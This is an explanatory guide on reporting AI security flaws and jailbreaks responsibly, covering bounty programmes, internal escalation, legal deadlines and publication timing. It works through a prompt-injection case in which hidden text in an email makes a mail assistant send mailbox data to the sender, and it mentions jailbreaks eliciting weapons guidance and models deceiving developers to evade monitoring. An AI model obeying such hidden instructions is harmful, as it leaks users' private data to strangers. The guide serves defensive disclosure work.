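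Engineers now have less time for each report. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, in November 2026 the company was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report was three times as long. Google attributes this to AI agents that find vulnerabilities and write the reports. Duplicates may describe genuine flaws, since several agents can find the same one, and Google doesn't give the share that were valid. But an engineer still has to read a long report to discover that it's a duplicate.

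The evidence of bad reports is stronger for Google's open-source bounty. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities there. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reproduces Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and the vast majority were invalid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had closed their bounty in January 2026.

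GitHub responded by enforcing its standards more strictly. Researchers may use AI, but they must check its output and reproduce the flaw before submitting, and they remain accountable for the report's accuracy. GitHub also now sends branded merchandise instead of cash for findings that lead to a small fix but don't show significant security impact.

Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. It also has each submitter declare that they are the rightful author of the underlying work, so the supervisor of an AI agent should know where the agent's proof of concept came from.

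OpenAI has raised the reward for reports that include a reliable proof of concept. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the company says such a proof helps its engineers isolate a bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and understand its impact. Clubic puts the bonus for reproducible proof at 15%, which would add $4,500 to a $30,000 bounty. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly present the change as a response to AI-written reports. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports a 30% bonus for flaws in recent features, twice the bonus for reproducible proof.

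To teach by example, Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, once it has fixed the flaw and a waiting period has passed. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits before publication. This should help people who want to write better reports, but it probably won't deter anyone who submits unchecked output by the hundred, since a rejected report has almost no consequences for them. GitHub's approach is more likely to deter them, because a rejection there can lower the sender's reputation score.

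A tester who drafts a report with AI should follow the report's steps by hand before sending it, using only what is on the page. This catches invented menu items and missing settings. The tester should then cut the background and any consequences that nobody tested. Similarly, when an automated system finds a vulnerability that OpenAI plans to report to others, OpenAI requires a security engineer to review the report before it goes out.

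Testers should also read the programme's current notices before writing a report. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic warned that it was already working on a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt and would probably close new reports of them as duplicates.

### A poor report and a better one

A poor report of the mail test might contain these sentences.

| Sentence in the report | Fault |
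|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: jailbreak exposes every customer's mailbox" | The tester used one mailbox, their own. The word "jailbreak" may also get the report rejected as out of scope |
| "As AI transforms the way we communicate, email security has never been more important." | The engineer learns nothing from this |
| "I sent an email with hidden instructions and the assistant leaked private data." | No payload, accounts or user request. The "private data" was an invented string |
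| "It works almost every time." | No count, so an engineer who sees two failures can't tell whether they are normal |
| "Attackers could also steal attachments and delete mail." | The tester tried neither |
| "The model was never trained to resist this." | A guess about the cause, written as a fact |
| "See screenshot." | No time or conversation identifier to search for in the logs |
| "Confirm my reward within 48 hours or I will publish." | A threat, which can cost the tester legal protection |

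The better version takes its facts from the test record and leaves the hidden text in an attachment.

> Title: Hidden text in an email makes the assistant send mailbox data to the sender
>
> Summary: Hidden text in a message from account A made account B's assistant find a test string in B's mailbox and mail it to A. I own both accounts.
>
> Steps (website 4.18.2, free accounts, memory off, model not displayed):
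>
> 1. Put MARKER-7Q4X-TEST in a message in B's mailbox.
> 2. Send payload.eml from A to B.
> 3. As B, start a new conversation and type "Summarize this morning's mail". Don't open the message.
>
> Expected: The assistant summarizes the mail and sends nothing.
>
> Observed: The string reached A in 15 of 20 trials on 6 October 2026, from 07:14 to 11:31 UTC. In 3 control runs without the hidden text, the assistant sent nothing.
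>
> Impact: The sender received mailbox data although B's user didn't open or click anything. I infer that real mail could leak the same way, but I haven't tested this. Suggested severity: high.
>
> Limits: I stopped after trial 20. I didn't test attachments, contacts or business accounts. I saw nobody else's data.
>
> Publication: I'd like to publish after the fix, on a date we agree on.
>
> Attachments (encrypted): payload, tool calls and conversation identifiers. Please don't open the payload with an AI tool.

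## Whom to tell inside the organisation

An employee who finds a flaw in the company's own product should first report it to the team that owns the affected component or, if the owner is unclear, to the security response team, which handles vulnerabilities and attacks. Hardly any of the hundreds of colleagues a single message can reach would be able to repair the flaw, so everyone else should hear about it when there is something for them to do.

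A contractor follows the same procedure but starts with the person the contract names to receive findings. The contractor's own manager usually needs to know only that a report exists.

### Getting a named person to accept the report

Several teams could own the mail-assistant flaw. One configures the model that followed the hidden text, another maintains the tool that sent the message, and a third runs the mail service. The company's service directory may show which team should handle it. If the tester can't find the owner within half an hour, they should hand the problem to the security response team, which often has someone on duty at night.

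The full report goes into a ticket that only people on its access list can open. The tester should restrict access before pasting anything, because many bug trackers email the text of a new ticket to everyone who follows the project. The tester can check the restriction by asking a colleague who isn't on the list to open the link.

The tester then sends a short notice without the payload. For the mail flaw it might look like this.

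> Subject: TLP:AMBER+STRICT Mail assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming mail
>
> Hidden text in an email can make the assistant send mailbox data to the email's sender. I have reproduced this between two test accounts. I saw no customer data, and I don't know whether anyone else has found the flaw.
>
> The full report is in a restricted ticket at [LINK]. Please don't try the attack in your own mailbox.
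>
> Could one of you confirm by 15:00 UTC that you have taken this on? If I don't hear by then, I'll phone the security duty engineer.

The label in the subject line limits who may see the notice. It comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common standard for sharing sensitive information.

When a notice goes to a team's shared inbox, each member may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The tester therefore needs one named person to accept the report, and they should agree on a date for the next step. That step could be reproducing the flaw by noon the next day, since an engineer usually can't promise a repair date on the first day. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* sets out a similar routine for reports from outside, in which staff validate the report, calculate a severity score, open an issue with a due date and notify the relevant colleagues.

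If an AI agent found the flaw, its supervisor should send the notice so that the owner has a person to call with questions. Somebody should also check who can read a ticket before the agent puts a payload in it.

### Who else needs to know, and when

Privacy and legal staff need to hear the same day if the test exposed a real person's data, because the company may have to notify a regulator. They need to know what kind of data it was, whose it probably was, when it appeared and who has seen it, but they don't need the payload.

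Incident responders, who contain attacks in progress, need to hear at once if somebody seems to be exploiting the flaw. The tester will rarely know whether anyone is, so an engineer with permission to read the logs should search them for similar messages as soon as the owner has confirmed the flaw. The engineer will need the payload, or at least a distinctive part of it, to run that search.

Telling customer support can wait until the owning team changes something that customers will notice. If the team switches off mail sending for a day, for example, support staff need a sentence explaining that the feature is temporarily unavailable.

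### What goes wrong in a broad channel

Suppose the tester instead posts the whole report, payload included, in a company chat channel with 600 members. Within an hour, a few of them have tried the attack on their own live mailboxes. The engineers searching the logs find dozens of suspicious messages and have to work out which came from curious colleagues and which, if any, came from an attacker.

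Many people who read a post about a flaw agree that it looks serious and go back to work. The one engineer who could fix it may be on holiday, or may see forty replies and assume that somebody is already handling it.

The tester can delete the post but not every copy of it. The chat program has probably emailed copies to people who were offline, and the company's search engine may have indexed the text. An AI assistant that uses company documents to answer questions may also have a copy. It could repeat the attack to an employee who asks why the mail assistant is acting oddly, or follow the instructions in the hidden text itself.

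Someone in a large channel might recognise the problem or know who owns the component. The tester can get most of that benefit by asking there, "Who owns outgoing mail for the assistant?" without saying why.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Labels help once people start sharing a report. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the most widely used set, the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. It has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

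| Label | Who may have the information | Use in the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A phone call telling the incident lead which customer an attacker has targeted |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | A warning to a security firm, which may pass it to the companies it protects |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation only | The notice to the owning team |
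| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of the type of flaw for security staff at other AI companies |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public account after the repair |

For the payload, TLP:AMBER+STRICT with the added words "repair team only" works better than TLP:RED. FIRST lets the source of the information add such restrictions. Under TLP:RED, the engineer who accepted the report couldn't show the payload to the colleague who maintains the sending tool without first asking the tester, who might be unavailable.

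The label goes in the subject line of an email or directly before the information in a chat message. Anyone wanting to share more widely than the label permits must get explicit permission from the source. The labels work only if people follow them. FIRST doesn't cover encryption or handling rules, and it leaves automated exchange to the system's designers. An AMBER label therefore won't keep a message out of an AI assistant's index unless someone also restricts the assistant's access.

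### Three thefts of bug records

Keeping the audience small takes effort, and the best evidence that it's worthwhile comes from cases in which somebody stole records of unfixed flaws.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed in *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) that an attacker had broken into its bug tracker. The attacker used the account of someone with access to restricted bugs, who had apparently reused the password on another website that was breached. The attacker had had access for at least a year. According to Mozilla, the attacker opened 185 restricted records, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of these. Somebody used one of the other ten to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

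Every privileged account was a possible way in, so Mozilla reduced both the number of privileged users and what each could see. But the figures support fixing flaws quickly at least as strongly as they support secrecy, because the 43 records of flaws Mozilla had already fixed were probably of little use to an attacker.

The evidence of harm is weaker in Microsoft's case. Microsoft declined to discuss the incident, and Reuters' *BACK IN 2013* (2017) relies on five former employees. They said hackers had broken into the company's internal database of flaws, including critical unfixed ones in Windows, and that little more than a password protected it. Microsoft studied later attacks on other organisations. According to the former employees, attackers had used flaws in the database, but Microsoft concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five thought the study couldn't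 rule out a link. It relied partly on automatic crash reports, and sophisticated attacks often don't cause crashes. Microsoft afterwards separated the database from its corporate network and required a second login step.

In 2022 a HackerOne employee who was authorised to read customers' vulnerability reports in order to triage them copied some and anonymously reported the same flaws to the same customers, hoping for bounties. TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats* says that HackerOne notified seven customers whom the employee had contacted. A user on a message board blamed the company for giving too many staff access. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, replied that this access was central to the employee's daily work, according to The Stack (2022).

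Rice's answer is fair, since somebody has to read the reports. A short access list can't stop a dishonest person who belongs on it, but good logs make that person easier to find. The Stack credits monitoring and logging with helping to contain the incident, and HackerOne identified a likely culprit within 11 hours of receiving a customer's detailed concerns. The logs would have narrowed the search far less if 600 people had opened the same reports.

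All three thieves took records from large collections, which are worth more to a thief than a single ticket. The cases are therefore better evidence about who should be able to browse a whole bug database than about whether a sixth engineer may see the mail payload. The EU has recently created another such collection by requiring manufacturers to report exploited flaws to a central platform, often before a patch exists. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls this collection an extraordinary target.

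### The case for telling more people

Telling too few people also causes problems. The company may also sell a calendar assistant that reads invitations with the same code, and that team won't learn about the flaw if it can't open the ticket. The owner of the mail assistant may have a launch next week and a strong reason to call the flaw minor.

Secrecy also makes it easier to neglect old flaws. Three of the severe flaws in Mozilla's tracker stayed unfixed for 131, 157 and 335 days after the attacker read about them, and nobody outside could have asked why. A flaw that staff find in a hosted product may never appear in a public catalogue. OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside its standard internal security processes, and the company generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. Schneier thought private reporting worked only while the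 finder could threaten to publish, which an employee usually can't do.

These are good reasons to tell more people about the flaw, but few of those people need the payload. The calendar team could work from a notice like this: "An assistant that reads text from strangers can be made to send data to them. Check whether yours asks the user before it sends anything." That is enough for the team to design a test of its own product, though doing so will take longer than running a ready-made attack. If the team gets stuck, the owner can add one of the team's engineers to the ticket. An attacker would learn very little from the notice, because prompt injection is widely known.

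The tester should add a second recipient to the ticket on the first day, in case its owner plays the flaw down. This should preferably be a senior security person who doesn't report to the head of the product. Every restricted ticket also needs a date for its next step so that it doesn't sit in a backlog, and the company's leaders should regularly see how many such tickets are open and how old they are. They can be given a list of ages and severities, which contains nothing a thief could use. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies consider giving their boards similar figures on the vulnerabilities they report to EU authorities.

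### Raising the report

If the agreed date passes without a response, the tester should remind the person who accepted the report. If there is still no response a working day later, it's reasonable to raise the report with the second recipient, then the owner's manager, then the head of security. A serious flaw that somebody may already be exploiting justifies taking all these steps in one afternoon. Each message should state what the owner agreed to do, what has happened since and what an attacker could gain in the meantime, but the payload should stay in the ticket.

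If the owner disagrees about the severity, the tester can ask them to write their reason in the ticket, along with the name of whoever accepts the risk. The owner may be right, for example because a filter the tester couldn't see blocks the attack for most customers. If the reason is sound, the tester should not pursue the matter further.

### Whistleblower protection

An employee who believes that managers are hiding something dangerous or illegal may have a legal right to go further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, protects employees of frontier developers (companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them,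 or another protected employee with authority to investigate the problem.

They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

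Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports through it. Every quarter, the company must share the disclosures with its officers and directors, except any whom that person has accused.

The mail-assistant flaw almost certainly falls below SB 53's threshold for danger. California's older general law may be more useful, because it protects any employee who tells a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. It could cover a tester who learns that the company has concealed a data breach it had to report, but it wouldn't cover one who thinks the company is taking too long to fix a flaw. Both laws list the people an employee may tell, and neither covers posting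 the payload online.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that neither law covers contractors, although AI companies often use them for red teaming. LawAI also considers the state's maximum penalty for retaliation, $10,000 per violation, too small to deter a large developer, though employees can also sue for damages. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and their staff, and it covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. Anyone thinking of reporting outside the company should speak to a lawyer first, since the protection depends on who they are, what they report and to whom.

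### Legal deadlines that an internal finding can start

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products. The Act covers connected software and hardware, and the cloud services those products need to work. A mail assistant with a phone app is probably covered, but one that exists only as a website may not be. Legal staff should determine whether the Act covers a product before anyone finds a flaw in it.

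The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month. Fines for breaking the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

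An authorised test between the tester's own accounts doesn't start this clock. As ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* paraphrases the rule, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. But the log search after the test can start the clock. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's non-binding guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty that somebody is exploiting the flaw.

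Suppose the engineers find on Thursday morning that a stranger sent a customer a similar message and received some of the customer's mail in return. They spend a few hours ruling out another authorised test, and by 15:00 they are reasonably certain that the attack was real. The early warning is then due by 15:00 on Friday and the full notification by 15:00 on Sunday. The company also has to tell affected users about the attack and any steps they can take to protect themselves.

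The engineers should write down when they became certain, and why. The EU's reporting form doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the company has to prove this from its own records (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). Regulators don't need the payload on the first day. In Werry and colleagues' list of form fields, even the general nature of the vulnerability is optional in the early warning, and a full description is required only in the final report.

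The customer's leaked mail may trigger a second deadline. EU data protection law gives companies 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A leak caused by a test can also count as a breach, so privacy staff can't wait for signs of an attacker.

The AI Act, as enacted in 2024, also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. They have up to 15 days, and less for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. An amending regulation has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An ordinary mail assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. Makers of the most capable general-purpose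 models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

In California, SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The one kind of critical safety incident that doesn't involve actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An internal tester could be the first to notice this, and should call the legal team the same day.

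### The mail assistant's first week

Suppose the mail tester works for the assistant's maker and finishes the record at 12:05 UTC on a Tuesday. The service directory lists the model team as the owner, but that team's duty engineer says another team maintains the sending tool. The tester opens a restricted ticket and sends the notice to the security response team. At 13:10 a response engineer accepts it and adds the lead of the mail-tools team. The head of product security is the second recipient. They agree to reproduce the flaw by noon on Wednesday.

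On Wednesday morning the response engineer runs the payload ten times in a private copy of the system, and it works seven times. That afternoon the mail-tools team temporarily makes the assistant ask for confirmation before it writes to any address the user has never written to. Support staff get two sentences about the new confirmation prompt. Another engineer starts searching the production logs, and the legal team hears that a result is due on Thursday.

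The search finds only the tester's messages, which the engineer can recognise from the account names and times in the report, so no regulatory deadline starts. The company keeps these logs for just 30 days, so the engineer writes in the ticket only that nobody has exploited the flaw in that period.

On Friday the response team sends the notice about the type of flaw to the owners of every other assistant that reads text from outside the company. On Monday the calendar team replies that its assistant also follows instructions hidden in invitations but has no tool for sending anything. That flaw gets its own ticket and a lower severity.

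The mail-tools lead had promised a plan for the permanent repair by the same Monday, but none arrives. The tester sends a reminder, gets no reply, and raises the report with the head of product security on Tuesday. The lead has moved to an urgent launch, and the ticket is still assigned to them. By the afternoon a different engineer has accepted the ticket and set a new date. Without the agreed date, the tester might have assumed for weeks that the work was going on.

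### What to share after the repair

Once a retest has shown that the repair works, far more people should hear what happened. Engineers on other products can learn from an account of the type of flaw, the missing safeguard, the success rate before and after the repair, and the time each step took. The account should include the missed Monday and explain that the ticket was left without an owner, but it should not name the lead.

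Mozilla publishes its security bugs once they are no longer dangerous, and a company can apply the same test to its internal records. A payload may stay dangerous for longer than an ordinary exploit, because a lightly reworded version might still work on the calendar assistant or on another company's product. Until the owners of those products have checked, the payload should stay in the restricted ticket and in the automated tests that the owning team runs before each release. Staff training can use a version that makes an assistant add a harmless word to a summary.

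## Reporting to another company and deciding when to publish

A researcher outside a company has to choose which of its channels to report through. An employee who finds a flaw in another company's product makes the same choice, after checking who at their own company sends such reports. The choice also affects publication, because some programmes accept reports only from people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

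### Choosing between the security and safety channels

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all handle reports of security flaws separately from reports of jailbreaks and harmful content. The table lists their reporting channels, but a tester should check them again before sending a report, because a channel can close, as part of Google's open-source bounty did.

| Company | Security flaws | Jailbreaks and harmful content | If the report goes to the wrong place |
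|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A form on HackerOne | Email | Neither its policy nor its bounty rules mention forwarding |
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty or, for hijacked AI agents, Safety Bug Bounty | Private campaigns when one is open; otherwise a separate form | Staff may move it between the two bounties |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Feedback buttons inside the product | A tester who is unsure can use the general Google and Alphabet programme |

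The mail-assistant flaw belongs with the security flaws because data left a mailbox, but each company would handle it a little differently.

Anthropic's rules don't mention prompt injection, so the mail tester should use the security form, describe the leak first, and ask where to send the report if that form is the wrong one. For jailbreaks, Anthropic's disclosure policy (last updated in February 2025) lists usersafety@anthropic.com, while its bounty rules (posted in May 2026) list modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. Trying the newer address first makes sense.

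*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes another Anthropic channel, for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing, and may report the same jailbreak to other AI developers. Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks is far more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak. The danger of spreading biological text could also explain some of the difference.

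OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent, although many security people would think of the security bounty first. The security bounty covers flaws that let people reach data or features beyond their permissions, so the mail flaw arguably fits both. Choosing the wrong programme matters little, because staff from both triage submissions together. OpenAI asks people to report security incidents immediately, in encrypted form.

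SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injection but covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them. The mail tester should therefore report the finding by its effect, as a data leak.

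TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes a passage in which Google says it wants people to report jailbreaks through in-product feedback. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could label a response as unsafe but had nowhere to explain how they had produced it. They got no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. That may be good enough for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not for one that produces weapons instructions. Someone with a finding that serious could send the general Google and Alphabet programme a short notice without the payload and ask for the right contact.

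A company may close a report as out of scope even if it accepts that the flaw is real. The tester should ask which team handles such flaws and whether the company's limits on publication still apply.

### Flaws that affect several makers

Suppose the mail tester learns that the assistant's language model comes from a second company, which also supplies it to three rival mail assistants. All of them may follow instructions in hidden text.

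Anthropic advises testers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. This lets the tester control what each company learns about the others' products. But the tester has to fill in every form, chase every reply, and persuade whichever company fixes its product first to wait for the rest before publishing.

Anthropic asks finders not to tell third parties about a flaw until it has given written notice, but it also promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other services. The mail tester can stay within both terms by writing only about the recipient's product. If the tester had no permission to test that product, they can write that hidden text hijacked another company's assistant and that they haven't tried it on the recipient's.

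Non-disclosure agreements make it harder to report a jailbreak to more than one company. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it's unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak to Anthropic's or OpenAI's private bounty may then report it to other makers. Someone who suspects that several models share a weakness should get a written answer to that question before signing.

FLARE-AI lets a reporter fill in one form instead of a separate one for each recipient. Longpre and colleagues built it partly because researchers kept asking them where to report flaws that affect several developers. The reporter can choose from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases, and the system emails them the report or sends it through a direct software connection. When a report names a particular model, the system adds the relevant recipients to the list. The reporter can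 also download the report without the server storing it.

The tester should check that list before sending, because incident databases exist partly to inform the public and shouldn't receive the payload while the attack still works. FLARE-AI can't make a company reply, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and dependent on companies choosing to engage.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has accepted vulnerability reports since 1988, takes over more of the work. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it arranges fixes with the affected vendors, organises a period of secrecy, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Reporters can stay anonymous, and since July 2026 FLARE-AI has been able to pass reports directly into CERT/CC's process. CERT/CC mostly handles ordinary software, so the mail tester should explain that the attack works only some of the time and that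 a fix may make it succeed less often without stopping it entirely. Before handing the case over, they should also ask what publication deadline CERT/CC will apply.

When a vulnerability affects two companies, it is usually simplest to send each a separate report. A coordinator is worth the extra time when many companies are affected, or when an early announcement by one would show attackers how to hit the others.

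### The proposal for a jailbreak clearing house

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), their proposal for wider legal protection, that companies can't find all the serious flaws in their own general-purpose models. Many flaws also carry over from one company's model to another's, so they proposed a standard report format and shared infrastructure to get each report to everyone it affects. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of that infrastructure.

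Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify all the affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to respond. After that, the clearing house would help the finder publish and would pay the finder a bounty funded by the companies. It would also publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks and how long companies take to fix them.

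Gleave and Barton-Cooper's best argument is that companies now rate jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and a company that has advertised its resistance to outside testers has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that, even with his contacts, companies dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs. This account comes from people who find jailbreaks professionally, and the companies may describe the same disputes differently.

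A store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger in centralising flaw reports, and the break-in at Mozilla's bug tracker shows that it's real. FLARE-AI avoids the problem by not keeping reports centrally. A clearing house couldn't do the same, because its staff would need the jailbreaks to grade them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearing house to host shared data that companies could use to train their filters.

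Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. If the clearing house sends a payload to ten companies and three governments, one careless recipient can leak it despite everyone else's precautions, and it may be impossible to work out who did. It would be safer, as it is inside a company, to send most recipients only a description and send the payload to a named person at each affected company, though some companies would then start their repairs a day later.

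Neither objection applies to a common grading scale, because companies can adopt one without pooling payloads. Anthropic has published one for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### When nobody answers

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, although the company instructs people in its bounty rules to report problems with its models to that address.

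Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues. They have no direct evidence that this happened at xAI, and an outsider couldn't distinguish it from a shortage of staff.

A tester should treat an automated reply as no reply, since it doesn't show that a person has read the report. Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to acknowledge reports within three business days. If the mail tester sent the report on Tuesday 6 October 2026, a reminder through the same channel would be reasonable by Monday 12 October.

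If that fails, the tester should try a second contact a few days later, such as the address for questions about the disclosure policy or an employee who works on vulnerability reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often needed personal contacts to get the right team's attention. A tester without such contacts can ask publicly who handles the company's security reports, as long as they don't describe the flaw.

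By 21 October, 15 days after the report, it's time to consider bringing in a coordinator. If another software maker hasn't answered Anthropic's report after 15 days, Anthropic goes to an outside coordinator, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI reserves the right to take its findings to CERTs or CISA without the vendor's consent.

These companies give outside researchers less freedom than they give themselves. A researcher who brings in CERT/CC without written notice from Anthropic may be breaking its rule about third parties, which could weaken their safe harbor. So the researcher should use the second reminder to say that they plan to contact CERT/CC, and give the company a chance to object. If the company doesn't reply, going to CERT/CC is still far easier to defend than publishing.

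The last step is to set a date. The tester might write:

> I reported this flaw on 6 October and have had no reply from a person. I plan to publish a general description, without the payload, on 4 January 2027. If you need longer, please tell me by 14 December what remains to be done.

The tester asks for nothing in return, so the message isn't extortion. The publication date is 90 days after the report. But if a company's rules require its consent, a tester who publishes without it can still lose legal protection, so they should talk to a lawyer first.

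A company may reject a report rather than ignore it, and rejections are far more common than repairs. In the first year of Google's rewards for generative AI bugs, about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to make a change. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes this as similar to the rate across Google's wider programme.

### Three positions on when to publish

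Culp and Schneier argued over full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once. It would let users of the mail assistant switch it off the same day, but most would never see the warning. Many jailbreakers post their findings straight to social media, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to reporting channels being hard to find. Immediate publication is easiest to justify when attackers are already using the flaw, and even then a warning doesn't need to include the payload.

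A second position is to publish after a fixed period. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix. If they do, the team waits another 30 days so that customers can install the fix. Otherwise, it publishes the details when the 90 days are up, as CyberScoop explains. The extra 30 days make less sense for a hosted assistant, because its users have nothing to install.

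Google Project Zero also announces that a flaw exists long before explaining it. Its *Reporting Transparency* lists the company, product, report date and deadline, without technical details. One entry lists a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. A similar entry for the mail assistant would put some pressure on its maker and give attackers very little information, since they already try hidden instructions on every assistant they can reach.

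The third position is to publish only with the owner's consent. Anthropic asks only to coordinate the timing, but researchers must wait for its written notice before publishing, and it sets no deadline for giving it. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's private campaigns covers all prompts, findings and communications. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article why anyone would sign such an agreement for the privilege of telling an organisation about its own faults.

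Google has asked for less. Its stance around 2024 was "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers had to give Google reasonable notice and, if they wanted a reward, time to repair the flaw. After that, Google didn't try to control what they published, and it commented on drafts they shared with it.

### The deadlines companies have announced

In the July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI told testers to keep a vulnerability confidential until its security team authorised release. The team aimed to do this within 90 days of receiving the report, but a tester who had heard nothing by day 91 still didn't have permission to publish. OpenAI's CVE policy of November 2025 gives no number of days. Under that policy, OpenAI asks the finder to keep the vulnerability secret until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", and then agrees on a timeline with the finder.

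Google automatically publishes high-reward reports submitted from December 2026 onward, but only after at least 30 days have passed since the fix and at least seven days since Google issued the reward and notified the researcher. It exempts special events and grants that may involve unreleased products.

The waiting period starts when Google fixes the flaw, so the rule sets no deadline for a fix, and a flaw that Google can reduce but not eliminate might never qualify. The announcement covers the general Google and Alphabet programme, and it is unclear from the text whether the separate AI programme is included. A researcher whose report qualifies should use the chance to propose edits, and should ask Google to leave out the payload if a rival's assistant still follows the same hidden text.

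Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic finds, with Claude's help, in other people's software. They generally don't apply to flaws that outside researchers find in Claude or Anthropic's other products, which still come under Anthropic's disclosure policy. A researcher therefore can't rely on the new deadlines to justify publishing a flaw in Claude after 30 days.

For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The previous deadline was 90 days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. It generally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

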